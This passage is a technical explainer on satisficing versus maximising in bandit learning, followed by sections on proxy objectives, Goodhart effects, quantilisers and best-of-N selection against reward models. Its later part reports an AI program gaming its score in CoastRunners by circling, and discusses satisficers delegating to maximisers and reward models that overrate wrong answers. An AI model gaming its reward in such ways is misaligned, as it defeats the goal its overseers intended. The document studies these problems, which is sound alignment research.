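3. Continue to play it while its average reward minus $\sqrt{4\ln n/n}$ is at least $\tau$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has played it since the second step began. If this lower confidence bound falls below $\tau$, start the next round.

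The maximising algorithm plays better arms as it learns, so later rounds tend to produce better candidates. The second step also gets longer each round, which narrows the margin in the third step.

Sat-UCB accepts an arm that might meet the threshold, while SELECT requires evidence that it does. Suppose a price earns 0.001 less than the threshold. A learner who rejects it only when its average is clearly too low could need millions of sales to reject it. SELECT instead checks the price's lower confidence bound, which is very likely to be below the threshold from the start. Feng and colleagues prove that, once the third step begins, SELECT drops an unsatisfactory candidate after about one further step on average, however small the shortfall.

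SELECT also rejects good candidates in the early rounds. An arm 0.15 above the threshold passes reliably only once the margin falls below 0.15, after about 1,270 plays. It would therefore usually fail until the sixth round, which starts after about 2,700 steps.

Feng and colleagues bound satisficing regret in terms of $m$, the best arm's margin over the threshold, rather than how far the other arms fall short. With $K$ arms, the upper bound is proportional to $K/m$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a continuous range of arms with a concave reward function, it grows in proportion to $1/m$. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $1/m$ in general, even with only two arms.

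If the only assumption about the function is that it can't change too steeply, the limit grows as $1/m^{D+1}$, where $m$ is the margin and $D$ is the number of quantities the learner has to set. For a shop that sets two prices, halving the margin multiplies the limit by about eight. If no arm reaches the threshold, the limit on SELECT's ordinary regret is nearly the same as the limit for the maximising algorithm it uses.

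Feng and colleagues simulated each algorithm 1,000 times for up to 5,000 steps. With four arms worth 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1 and a threshold of 0.93, SELECT had less satisficing regret than Sat-UCB and about as much as Sat-UCB+. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, which no arm could reach, SELECT had about the same ordinary regret as the maximising algorithm.

They also tested the reward function $1-16(x-0.25)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.3. Any $x$ from about 0.04 to 0.46 was good enough, and SELECT quickly found such values. Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+, which used a grid of evenly spaced arms, still hadn't settled after 5,000 steps because they kept returning to arms just below the threshold. SELECT did best again in a two-dimensional problem in which only about 6% of the possible choices were good enough.

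A later paper, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026), adds limited resources such as stock. In satisficing regret, a surplus at one step can't make up for a shortfall at another. Suppose a shop wants to earn 0.5 a day. One price earns 1 a day but sells stock too fast to use every day, and another earns 0.2. If the shop alternates between them, it earns 0.6 a day on average, yet its satisficing regret grows by 0.3 every second day. If it tosses a coin each morning to choose the price, it has no satisficing regret, because the measure then uses the expected reward of the coin toss. The new version of SELECT searches for a suitable mix of arms and holds back part of the budget in case the stock runs down faster than expected. Its satisficing regret stays constant if some mix meets the threshold within the budget.

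### When the maximiser overtakes

Satisficing regret also does not count the reward a learner gives up by settling. An operator who stays with the channel worth 0.80 has no further satisficing regret, but loses 0.15 per message against the best channel for as long as they stay. (The observed average of a channel worth exactly the threshold will eventually dip below it, though that can take a very long time, while the average of a channel worth 0.85 may never do so.) UCB1 sends many early messages over poor channels but uses them less and less often, so it must eventually earn more in total than an operator who has settled.

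The published limits give a rough idea of when. For the 20 channels, the sum of $2/d_i$ over the 19 inferior ones is about 142, so UCB1's long-run regret is about $142\ln T$. An operator who settles on the channel worth 0.80 has a regret of at least $0.15T$. The two are equal when

$$0.15\,T = 142\ln T,$$

or after about 8,600 messages.

| Channel the satisficer settles on | Loss per message | Estimated point at which UCB1 has earned more |
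|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 8,600 messages |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 13,500 messages |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 29,000 messages |
| 0.95 | 0 | never |

These figures are estimates from bounds. They leave out the satisficer's losses during its search, which would make UCB1 overtake sooner, and they apply a long-run rate to a fairly short period. Michel and colleagues' bound for a fixed number of steps is much looser, and guarantees that UCB1 is ahead of the operator on the 0.80 channel only after a little over 70,000 messages. UCB1 could overtake well before either figure, because its actual regret may be far below the bound.

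So even an operator who cares about total quality may well do better by settling for 0.8 when there are only a few thousand messages to send. Over a million messages, settling is almost certainly worse, unless the satisficer happens to settle on the best channel.

### The threshold as information

A threshold can also help a maximiser. In another of Michel and colleagues' tests, one arm was worth 1 and the other 19 were worth 0. With a threshold of 0.5, only the best arm is good enough, so satisficing and maximising both require finding it. Simple-Sat plays each bad arm at most 17 times on average, which limits its ordinary regret to 323. UCB1's regret grows in the long run as $38\ln T$, which passes 323 after about 5,000 steps and continues to rise.

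The satisficer has an advantage here because it knows that a number such as 0.5 separates the best arm from the rest, not because its standards are lower. UCB1 starts without that information. A maximiser who had it could also use Simple-Sat, which is based on an algorithm that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues designed in 2013 for maximisers who already know roughly how good the best arm is.

Without such knowledge, choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. The next table applies Simple-Sat's limit to the 20 channels.

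| Threshold | Channels that are good enough | Limit on satisficing regret | Largest possible lasting loss per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 147 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 746 | 0.15 |
| 0.925 | 1 | 29,000 | 0 |

As the threshold approaches the best arm's value, the loss from settling shrinks, but the upper bound on the loss from searching grows rapidly. With a threshold above 0.95, Simple-Sat picks arms at random, while Sat-UCB and SELECT fall back on maximising. These two algorithms therefore protect against a threshold that is too high, but they can't detect one that is too low, because they stop looking once an arm is good enough. Michel and colleagues suggest moving the threshold towards the best arm's value during learning, but they don't analyse such a rule.

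Apart from the threshold, the guarantees assume that the learner's model is right. Each arm must produce independent rewards around a fixed average, with extreme values no more common than in a normal distribution of known spread. Simple-Sat depends least on this last assumption, because it uses only averages and the threshold. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its limit for the 20 channels rises from 746 to about 2,970 but still does not grow with the number of rounds. Sat-UCB and SELECT use the assumed spread to calculate their margins, so if the noise is larger than assumed, the margins are too narrow and the proofs no longer apply.

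It matters even more that the arms' averages stay fixed. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that a single change in the arms' values at an unknown time can make satisficing regret grow with $\ln T$ again.

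## Bandit problems with too many arms, a wrong reward model or changing rewards

UCB1 and Sat-UCB start by playing every arm once. A website with a million possible advertisements and a thousand visitors can't do that. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, study this problem with a noiseless example. Each of $K$ arms has a fixed value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and playing an arm once reveals its value. After $t$ steps, no algorithm has more than a $t/K$ chance of having found the best arm. But a learner that settles for the first arm within $\varepsilon$ of 1 needs only $1/\varepsilon$ tries on average, however many arms there are.

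Thompson sampling, a popular maximising algorithm, does badly here. At each step it draws a possible value for every arm from that arm's current probability distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. The draw for a familiar arm is its known value, while the draw for an untried arm can be anything from 0 to 1. If there are enough untried arms, at least one of their draws will almost always exceed the value of the best familiar arm. With infinitely many arms, the algorithm never plays the same one twice, so its average reward is 0.5 per step.

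Russo and Van Roy give early losses more weight by using discounted regret,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\alpha^t\left(v^*-v(a_t)\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a discount factor below 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so Thompson sampling has a regret of 50. The satisficer's regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The first term bounds the extra loss during the search. The second is there because an acceptable arm is on average $\varepsilon/2$ below the top. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each term is 5, so the regret is at most 10. The exact regret is about 9.1.

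Thompson sampling ignores the discount factor, so this is a victory over one maximising algorithm, not over maximising. A maximiser that used the discount factor would compare keeping an arm worth $z$ for ever with trying one more. The two are equally good when

$$\frac{z}{1-\alpha} = \frac12 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left[z+\frac{(1-z)^2}{2}\right],$$

which gives $z = 0.909$. This maximiser would also settle for the first arm above a threshold, almost the same one as the satisficer's 0.9, and its regret would be only 0.04 lower. In most bandit problems, though, this calculation is far too large to carry out, as Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*.

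### Satisficing Thompson sampling

Rewards are usually noisy, so one trial can't show whether an arm is good enough. Satisficing Thompson sampling handles this by repeating the following steps.

1. For each arm tried so far, draw a possible value from the current beliefs about it.
2. Play the earliest-tried arm whose draw is within $\varepsilon$ of the top value.
3. If no draw is that high, play a new arm.

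An arm with one lucky reward will sometimes have a high draw and sometimes a low one, so the learner keeps testing it and others. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the draws for a good arm pass, and the learner settles on it.

Russo and Van Roy explain the advantage by the amount of information each goal requires. Identifying the best of $K$ arms, when each is equally likely to be the best, takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 8 bits for 250 arms and 20 for a million. With infinitely many arms, identifying the first one within $\varepsilon$ of the top takes

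$$\frac{-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, or about 4.7 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Their general bound on discounted regret has one term for the lasting loss from settling and another that grows with the square root of the information required. A larger tolerance increases the first term and reduces the second.

Russo, Tse and Van Roy compared the two algorithms in four problems with 250 arms, running each for 500 steps and averaging the results over 5,000 simulations. One problem had no noise, one had rewards of 0 or 1, one had normally distributed values and noise, and one had arms whose values depended on 250 shared quantities. In all four, the satisficing version's regret per step fell faster in the early steps. They had designed the problems so that a learner could find a good arm long before the best one. A learner that eventually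 finds the best arm will overtake one that has settled for a worse arm.

The right tolerance therefore depends on how many choices the learner will make. In another test, Russo and Van Roy set it to $3/\sqrt T$ for $T$ steps, which is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.03 for 10,000. In their simulations, total regret then appears to grow with $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate for this problem, but they have not proved that it does.

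### When the top value is lower than expected

The method requires the learner to know the distribution of the arms' values, the distribution of the noise and the top value. In the example without noise, the learner might believe that values go up to 1 when they are uniform between 0 and 0.8. No arm would then reach a threshold of 0.9, so the learner would try new arms for ever, earn 0.4 per step on average and do no better than Thompson sampling.

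| Rule | Discounted regret if the top value is 1 | Discounted regret if the top value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 50 | 40 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 9.1 | 40 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 16.1 | 7.6 |

By lowering the threshold to 0.75, the learner loses about 5 if the model is right and gains 32 if the top value is 0.8. As with the boat seller, the threshold protects the learner only if it is low enough to be realisable in the real environment.

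The 2017 version of the algorithm draws a value for every arm, including the untried ones, and compares the familiar arms with the highest draw, so it doesn't need to know the top value. This doesn't solve the problem, because the draws for untried arms come from the same mistaken beliefs. With infinitely many arms, the highest draw is still 1, and no real arm comes within 0.1 of it.

Limiting the search works better. Suppose the learner keeps the threshold of 0.9 but stops searching after 50 failures and returns to the best arm so far. If the top value is 0.8, its regret falls from 40 to about 17. If the model is right, the limit adds less than 0.01 to the regret, because the probability of 50 failures in a row is only 0.5%.

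### A simplified model of the rewards

A model can also be wrong about how the arms differ. In Russo and Van Roy's advertising example, each advertisement has known features, such as a celebrity's picture or bright colours. Its revenue is the sum of the effects of its features and an effect specific to that advertisement. To avoid testing every advertisement, the website might use a linear model that includes only the features and treats everything else as random noise. The model then predicts the same average revenue for all advertisements with the same features, and the learner treats a poor one's results as noise. Russo and Van Roy warn that standard algorithms can converge on poor advertisements for this reason, though they don't simulate it.

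A shop choosing among five prices shows how persistent such a mistake can be.

| Price | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 | £5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real average profit | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the shop assumes that profit rises or falls in a straight line with price. Thompson sampling draws a possible line and plays its highest point, which is always at one end. The linear version of UCB also picks an end, because its allowance for uncertainty curves upwards towards both ends. Both algorithms therefore alternate between £1 and £5 until they learn that £5 is better. They then keep charging £5, which earns 3 per sale, and never try £3, which would earn 5.

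More data don't remove this loss. If every fitted value is within $e$ of the real one, choosing the arm with the highest fitted value loses at most $2e$ per step compared with the best arm, but this bound doesn't shrink over time.

A satisficer with a threshold of 4 that judges each price by its own average profit would reject £5 and eventually settle on £2, £3 or £4. UCB1 also treats the prices separately, and it would do even better in the long run because it would choose £3 more and more often. So a learner can do well here without a threshold, as long as it checks each arm's actual results instead of relying on the line.

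Thompson sampling can also fail when its prior, meaning its initial beliefs, is wrong. Suppose arm A is known to be worth 0.5 and arm B is actually worth 0.7, but the learner's prior for B is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner tries B only when a value drawn from this prior exceeds 0.5, which happens about once in 3.5 million steps, so it will probably never try B. If the standard deviation were 0.5, it would try B within about six steps on average. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 tries B immediately because A isn't good enough, but one with a threshold of 0.4 stays with A.

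The damage from a wrong prior is limited by $\delta$, the total variation distance between the prior and the distribution that really produced the arms' values. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total over $T$ steps is at most $\delta T$ below what it would be if the prior were right, by the same pairing argument as for stopping rules. This bound applies to both threshold rules and Thompson sampling, so it doesn't favour either. It isn't useful in the many-armed example, where the real top value is 0.8, because $\delta$ is close to 1 when there are many arms.

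Russo and Van Roy tested a satisficer with a wrong model. They simulated 400 advertisements with two features, normally distributed effects and no noise, over 50 steps and 2,000 trials. The satisficer's model left out the features and treated the advertisements as unrelated.

| Algorithm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Satisficing Thompson sampling, right model | 1.21 |
| Satisficing Thompson sampling, features ignored | 0.79 |
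| Thompson sampling, right model | 0.67 |

Random choice would average 0. The satisficer did better with a wrong model than Thompson sampling did with the right one, because 50 steps are too few to search 400 advertisements for the best. The wrong model still reduced the satisficer's reward by about a third. The experiment didn't include Thompson sampling with the same wrong model, so it can't show whether satisficing reduces the harm from model error. No published test seems to compare a threshold rule with a maximiser when both use the same misspecified linear model or the same wrong prior.

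### Thresholds that move with experience

A learner whose threshold is out of reach could lower it, as Simon suggested. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, modelled satisficing mathematically with explicit aspiration levels. They found that it can lead to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and leads to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in the rest.

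A simple rule shows how noise can produce such a division. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and the aspiration level is a weighted average of past rewards. The learner stays with an arm after a reward that meets the level and switches after one that doesn't. If the level starts between 0 and 1, it stays there, so a 1 always meets it and a 0 never does. With two arms, one of which always gives 1, the learner finds that arm and stays for ever. If the better arm gives a 1 on only 80% of plays and the worse arm does so on 40%, the learner leaves the better arm after one reward in five and the worse arm after three in five. It spends 75% of its time on the better arm, so it earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.8 for always playing that arm.

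Judging arms by their average rewards can prevent this endless switching. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, give each arm the score

$$n_i(\hat v_i - H),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played the arm, $\hat v_i$ is its average reward and $H$ is the aspiration level. An untried arm scores 0. The learner plays the arm with the highest score, so it sticks with an arm that exceeds the level and tries another when every familiar arm falls short.

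Suppose two arms always give rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, and the level is fixed at 1. Each play lowers an arm's score by its shortfall, which is 0.5 for the worse arm and 0.2 for the better one. The learner keeps the scores about equal by playing the better arm 71% of the time. If the level then falls towards 0.8, the better arm's shortfall approaches zero and the learner plays it almost always.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the learner almost always moves its aspiration level part of the way towards the best average reward so far, which they call being "realistic". The level is also "ambitious", meaning that either it starts high or the learner occasionally raises it above the best average by a fixed amount. These increases never stop but become increasingly rare.

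With both adjustments, including the repeated increases, the proportion of steps on which the learner plays the best arm approaches 100%. This holds for any starting level and any arm distributions with finite means and variances. A high starting level alone gives a weaker guarantee, because how high it must be depends on the arms.

Both adjustments are necessary. A learner that is realistic but not ambitious may stay with the first arm it tries, even if it is a poor one, because the level approaches that arm's value. A learner that keeps a very high level plays all the arms about equally often. With a level of 10, for example, the arms worth 0.5 and 0.8 have similar shortfalls of 9.5 and 9.2.

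Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their learner can't have a wrong prior because it has no prior. But their result covers only what happens eventually. It puts no limit on the losses before then, and it requires a finite number of arms whose distributions never change.

The rule in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* ranks arms in the same way, since its score is Gilboa and Schmeidler's divided by the total number of plays. An earlier proof showed that the rule's regret stays finite if the level is fixed halfway between the values of the best and second-best arms, which the learner would have to know in advance. If the level is out of reach, the learner never stops exploring. In the paper's simulations with rewards of 0 or 1, adjusting the level in response to the evidence reduced regret. This directly supports the idea that adjusting the level can help when it starts too high,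 but the arms' values didn't change in those simulations.

### When a good arm stops being good

An arm's rewards can change, for example when customers' tastes shift with the seasons or competitors enter a market. A satisficer then has one advantage, because it can check whether its current arm is still good enough without extra trials. A maximiser must also play the other arms to find out whether one has become better.

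How quickly a satisficer notices a decline depends on how it averages past rewards. Suppose the radio operator has sent 1,000 messages on a channel with an average reward of 0.9 when that average drops to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, an operator who averages all past rewards won't switch until they have sent about 333 more messages. By then, the rewards since the drop will have fallen short of the threshold by a total of about 100. After 10,000 good messages, the delay and the loss would be ten times as large.

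The operator could average only the most recent readings. The table assumes, as before, that each reading has a standard deviation of 1.

| Readings in the average | Messages before the average falls to 0.8 | Chance that a channel worth 0.9 appears to be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.08% |

With a short memory, the operator detects the drop quickly but often abandons a good channel. To keep false alarms rare over $T$ messages, the number of readings remembered must grow with $\ln T$, and so must the delay in detecting a real change. This helps to explain Zhang and colleagues' result that satisficing regret grows with $\ln T$ again when rewards change. If the arms' values stay constant within each of $L$ periods and change between them, the best achievable satisficing regret grows roughly as $L\ln T$. If the learner knew when the changes would happen, it could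 start afresh each time and its regret would grow only with $L$.

They also describe a case in which satisficing regret stays constant however many changes occur. In this case, one arm is above the threshold throughout and no good arm ever falls below it, so changes can only add good arms. In other cases, their analysis still assumes that some arm is above the threshold in every period. If every arm fell below it, the threshold would have to be lowered.

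Zhang and colleagues cite maximising algorithms whose regret against the best arm of each period grows roughly with $\sqrt{LT}$. When changes are rare, this regret grows much faster than $L\ln T$, but the two measures aren't equivalent, because satisficing regret doesn't count the loss from failing to notice that another arm has become better.

The best threshold also depends on how fast the environment changes. In the earlier example with infinitely many arms and no noise, suppose each arm has a probability $c$ of changing at each step to a new random value between 0 and 1. A learner that stays with an arm until it falls below the threshold does best with a threshold of $1/(1+\sqrt c)$, and its average reward then equals that threshold.

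| Chance of change at each step | Best threshold | Average reward with that threshold | Average reward with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

When arms change often, a very good one isn't worth a long search because it won't last. A maximiser that knew $c$ would choose these thresholds too. A satisficer that kept its threshold at 0.9 would lose at most 0.05 per step in these cases.

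Thompson sampling has difficulty with rapid change for a similar reason. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, observe that it explores aggressively to find the current best arm, even though that information may soon be useless. They generalise satisficing Thompson sampling so that the learner aims for a good enough sequence of arms instead of the best arm at every moment. Such a sequence might change arms only when the current one has become much worse than the best. They prove that the learner can earn nearly as much as any such sequence that is sufficiently predictable, however much the environment changes.

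A learner can also deal with changing rewards without a threshold. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, proposed an algorithm that gives less priority to information that will soon be out of date. It did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. But the learner needs a model of how the rewards change, and that model could also be wrong.

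No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly compare a threshold rule with a maximiser designed for change in bandit problems where the arms' values change without warning. The closest experimental evidence for thresholds when conditions change comes from Saday and colleagues' diabetes simulations, but there the learner received an estimate of the relevant conditions before each choice.

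## Limiting optimisation when the objective is wrong

A bandit learner with a wrong model can compare its predictions with the rewards it receives, but this doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. People often can't measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a score that usually rises and falls with it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, the program maximised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and more practice at maximising that score would only have made it better at circling.

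### Where score and value come apart

Let $V$ be an option's real value and $X$ the error in its score, so that the score is $U = V + X$. An option can have a high score because its value is high or because the error is large and positive. Which is more likely as the score rises depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a rule that picks at random among the options whose score reaches a threshold, which they note could describe a satisficer. They assumed that real value $V$ and error $X$ are independent. If very large errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, and real value has no upper limit, the average real value of the chosen option rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones become rare more slowly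 than exponentially, and extreme real values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random from the whole set.

In the next table, real value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One score has normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The other is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 and 100 points too high for the remaining one, a crude substitute for a heavy tail.

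| Threshold | Average real value, normal errors | Average real value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

The score with rare large errors is the better guide up to a threshold of 3. But only about one option in 30,000 is really worth more than 4, while one in 1,000 scores that high by mistake. Someone who tested both scores on ordinary options would choose the one that is less reliable for the highest-scoring options. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a score can be accurate for typical answers and inaccurate for the answers it leads people to select.

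Rare large errors cause a worse problem than the optimiser's curse, because the highest-scoring options are then no better than average. With normally distributed errors, a high score exaggerates an option's value, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

### Why a threshold alone gives no protection

Suppose a newspaper's software scores 100,000 possible headlines for a story by predicted clicks. If the only libellous headline has the highest score, a maximiser publishes it.

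If 1,000 headlines reach a satisficer's threshold, including the libellous one, the satisficer might publish the libel too. If it picks at random among the 1,000, the risk is 1 in 1,000. If its search method tends to find the most sensational headlines first, it may publish the libel almost every time. If it takes the lowest-scoring acceptable headline, it never publishes the libel. The threshold is the same in all three cases, so the protection comes entirely from how the satisficer chooses among acceptable options.

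Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. If the system's objective is to satisfice, scoring 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, it still maximises its probability of success. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, however many more resources the first plan uses. If the system instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance, it can choose a modest plan, but it can also choose an extreme one.

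A satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximiser and leaving the task to it, because this is often an effective way to reach its threshold.

### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule, called a quantiliser, for choosing among the good options. It needs a score and a trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as how often a competent person would take each action.

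1. Rank the options by score.
2. Keep the best-scoring options that together make up a fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under $\gamma$.

When $q=1$, the quantiliser samples directly from the trusted distribution $\gamma$. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to options with nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

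Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantiliser picks option $a$. Options outside the top fraction have a probability of 0. Those inside it have a probability of $\gamma(a)/q$, except that an option on the boundary may have less. So $Q(a) \leq \gamma(a)/q$ for every option. Now let $c(a) \geq 0$ be a cost that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all options gives

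$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times its value under the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't assume anything about the size of the cost, where it falls or how it relates to the score.

In the newspaper example, suppose human editors would be equally likely to write any of the 100,000 headlines, so they would write the libellous one with probability 1 in 100,000. With $q$ at 1%, the quantiliser publishes it with at most 100 times that probability, or 1 in 1,000, even though it has the highest score.

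The satisficer that picked at random ran the same risk. But the quantiliser fixes the fraction of options it keeps, while the satisficer fixes the minimum score. If the satisficer raised that minimum until only ten headlines reached it, its risk would rise to 1 in 10.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, adds that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected score. If a rule picked some option more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution does, the guarantee would fail if the whole hidden cost fell on that option. A rule with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of each option $a$ at or below $\gamma(a)/q$, and the quantiliser gives the top-scoring options as much probability as that limit allows.

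If the trusted distribution has an expected hidden cost of $k$, the quantiliser's expected real value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. A smaller $q$ raises the expected score, but it also raises the limit on expected hidden cost, $k/q$. For example, suppose scores under the trusted distribution are uniform between 0 and 100, and $k$ is 0.5. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected score from 95 to 99.5, but lowers the guaranteed expected real value from 90 to 49.5.

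| $q$ | Expected score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The guarantee here is best at 10%. Finding this value requires an estimate of $k$, which depends on what the score leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent and leaves open how the agent could adjust its own threshold from experience.

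Quantilisers also have some protection against delegating a task by building a maximiser. A quantiliser can choose this plan at most $1/q$ times as often as people in the trusted distribution do, so if they almost never choose it, the quantiliser rarely will.

### Objections to quantilisers

The guarantee compares the quantiliser with the trusted distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. If editors wrote libellous headlines 1% of the time, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% could publish one every time without breaking the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also illustrates their appeal with a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe without having checked any particular apple. Requiring bad outcomes to be rare in the distribution is weaker than requiring the score to be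 reliable at its extremes, but it can still be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 headline in 100,000 is libellous, the newspaper would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no libel.

The proof also assumes that effects the score leaves out are never beneficial. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have hidden effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is 0, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. If the harmful half have slightly higher scores, a quantiliser with $q$ at 50% picks only harmful actions. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can't exceed $c$, a guarantee still holds but is lower by a further $(1-q)c/q$, which is 99 points for each point of possible benefit when $q$ is 1%. If hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee. This is a reason to use quantilisers for narrow tasks such as writing headlines, and not for running a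 company, where ordinary decisions can have large effects, good or bad.

The risk grows with repeated choices. At 1 in 1,000 per story, the newspaper has a 63% chance of publishing at least one libel in 1,000 stories, compared with about 1% for the editors. The expected number of libels is still at most 100 times the editors' number, so the guarantee holds if each choice does its harm separately, but it fails if the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, two headlines might be harmless separately but together reveal a confidential source. With $q$ at 1% for each, that pair could be 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as likely as under the editors.

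The newspaper could instead treat the whole sequence of headlines as one option and quantilise once. This restores the limit of 100, but applies much less selection to each headline. If the newspaper chose ten headlines separately, it would have to draw each one from the top 63% to keep the same overall limit.

Finally, the best options may be rare in the trusted distribution. If editors would write a brilliant headline once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% picks it at most once in 10,000. Arbital raises this problem for long-run outcomes, since a very good future may be improbable if things go on as usual. The problem has no full solution, because a quantiliser that uses only the score and the trusted distribution can't distinguish an unusual option that is brilliant from one that is harmful. Anyone who can distinguish them could use that knowledge to improve the score.

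### Quantilisers in simulated tasks

Carey compared quantilisers with maximisers and plain imitation in three simulated tasks. People first demonstrated each task, and the quantilisers imitated the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish |
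| Make a one-legged robot hop forwards | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but this was a fairly easy test because Carey had designed the tasks so that the proxy and the real goal would diverge. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with $q$ at 1%, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The proof also doesn't strictly apply to quantilisers in practice, because they have only a sample of demonstrations and an approximate way of copying them.

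*When to use quantilization* argues that quantilising is worthwhile only if some fairly common options are much better than average, and recommends imitation otherwise. In the hopping task, the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores did have better real results.

### Selecting a language model's answers

Developers often improve a language model's output with best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model. The reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer or which are correct. The choice of $N$ limits the optimisation much as $q$ does. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the $N$ draws, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-$N$ therefore has the same guarantee against hidden costs as a quantiliser with $q = 1/N$.

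Suppose a language model answers correctly 20% of the time. Another 1% of its answers are wrong but contain something that the reward model greatly overrates. The remaining 79% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the reward model correctly ranks them last. Best-of-$N$ succeeds if the draws include at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability

$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

| Answers generated | Chance of selecting a correct answer | Chance of selecting an overrated answer |
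|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 4% |
| 14 | 83% | 13% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

With best-of-$N$, generating more than 14 answers makes the result worse. A satisficer would generate answers one at a time and take the first that scores at least as high as a correct answer. It would be right about 95% of the time and need fewer than five attempts on average. It beats best-of-$N$ at every $N$ because it doesn't favour overrated answers over correct ones. But the threshold must be well placed. If it were higher than any correct answer's score, the satisficer would accept only overrated answers.

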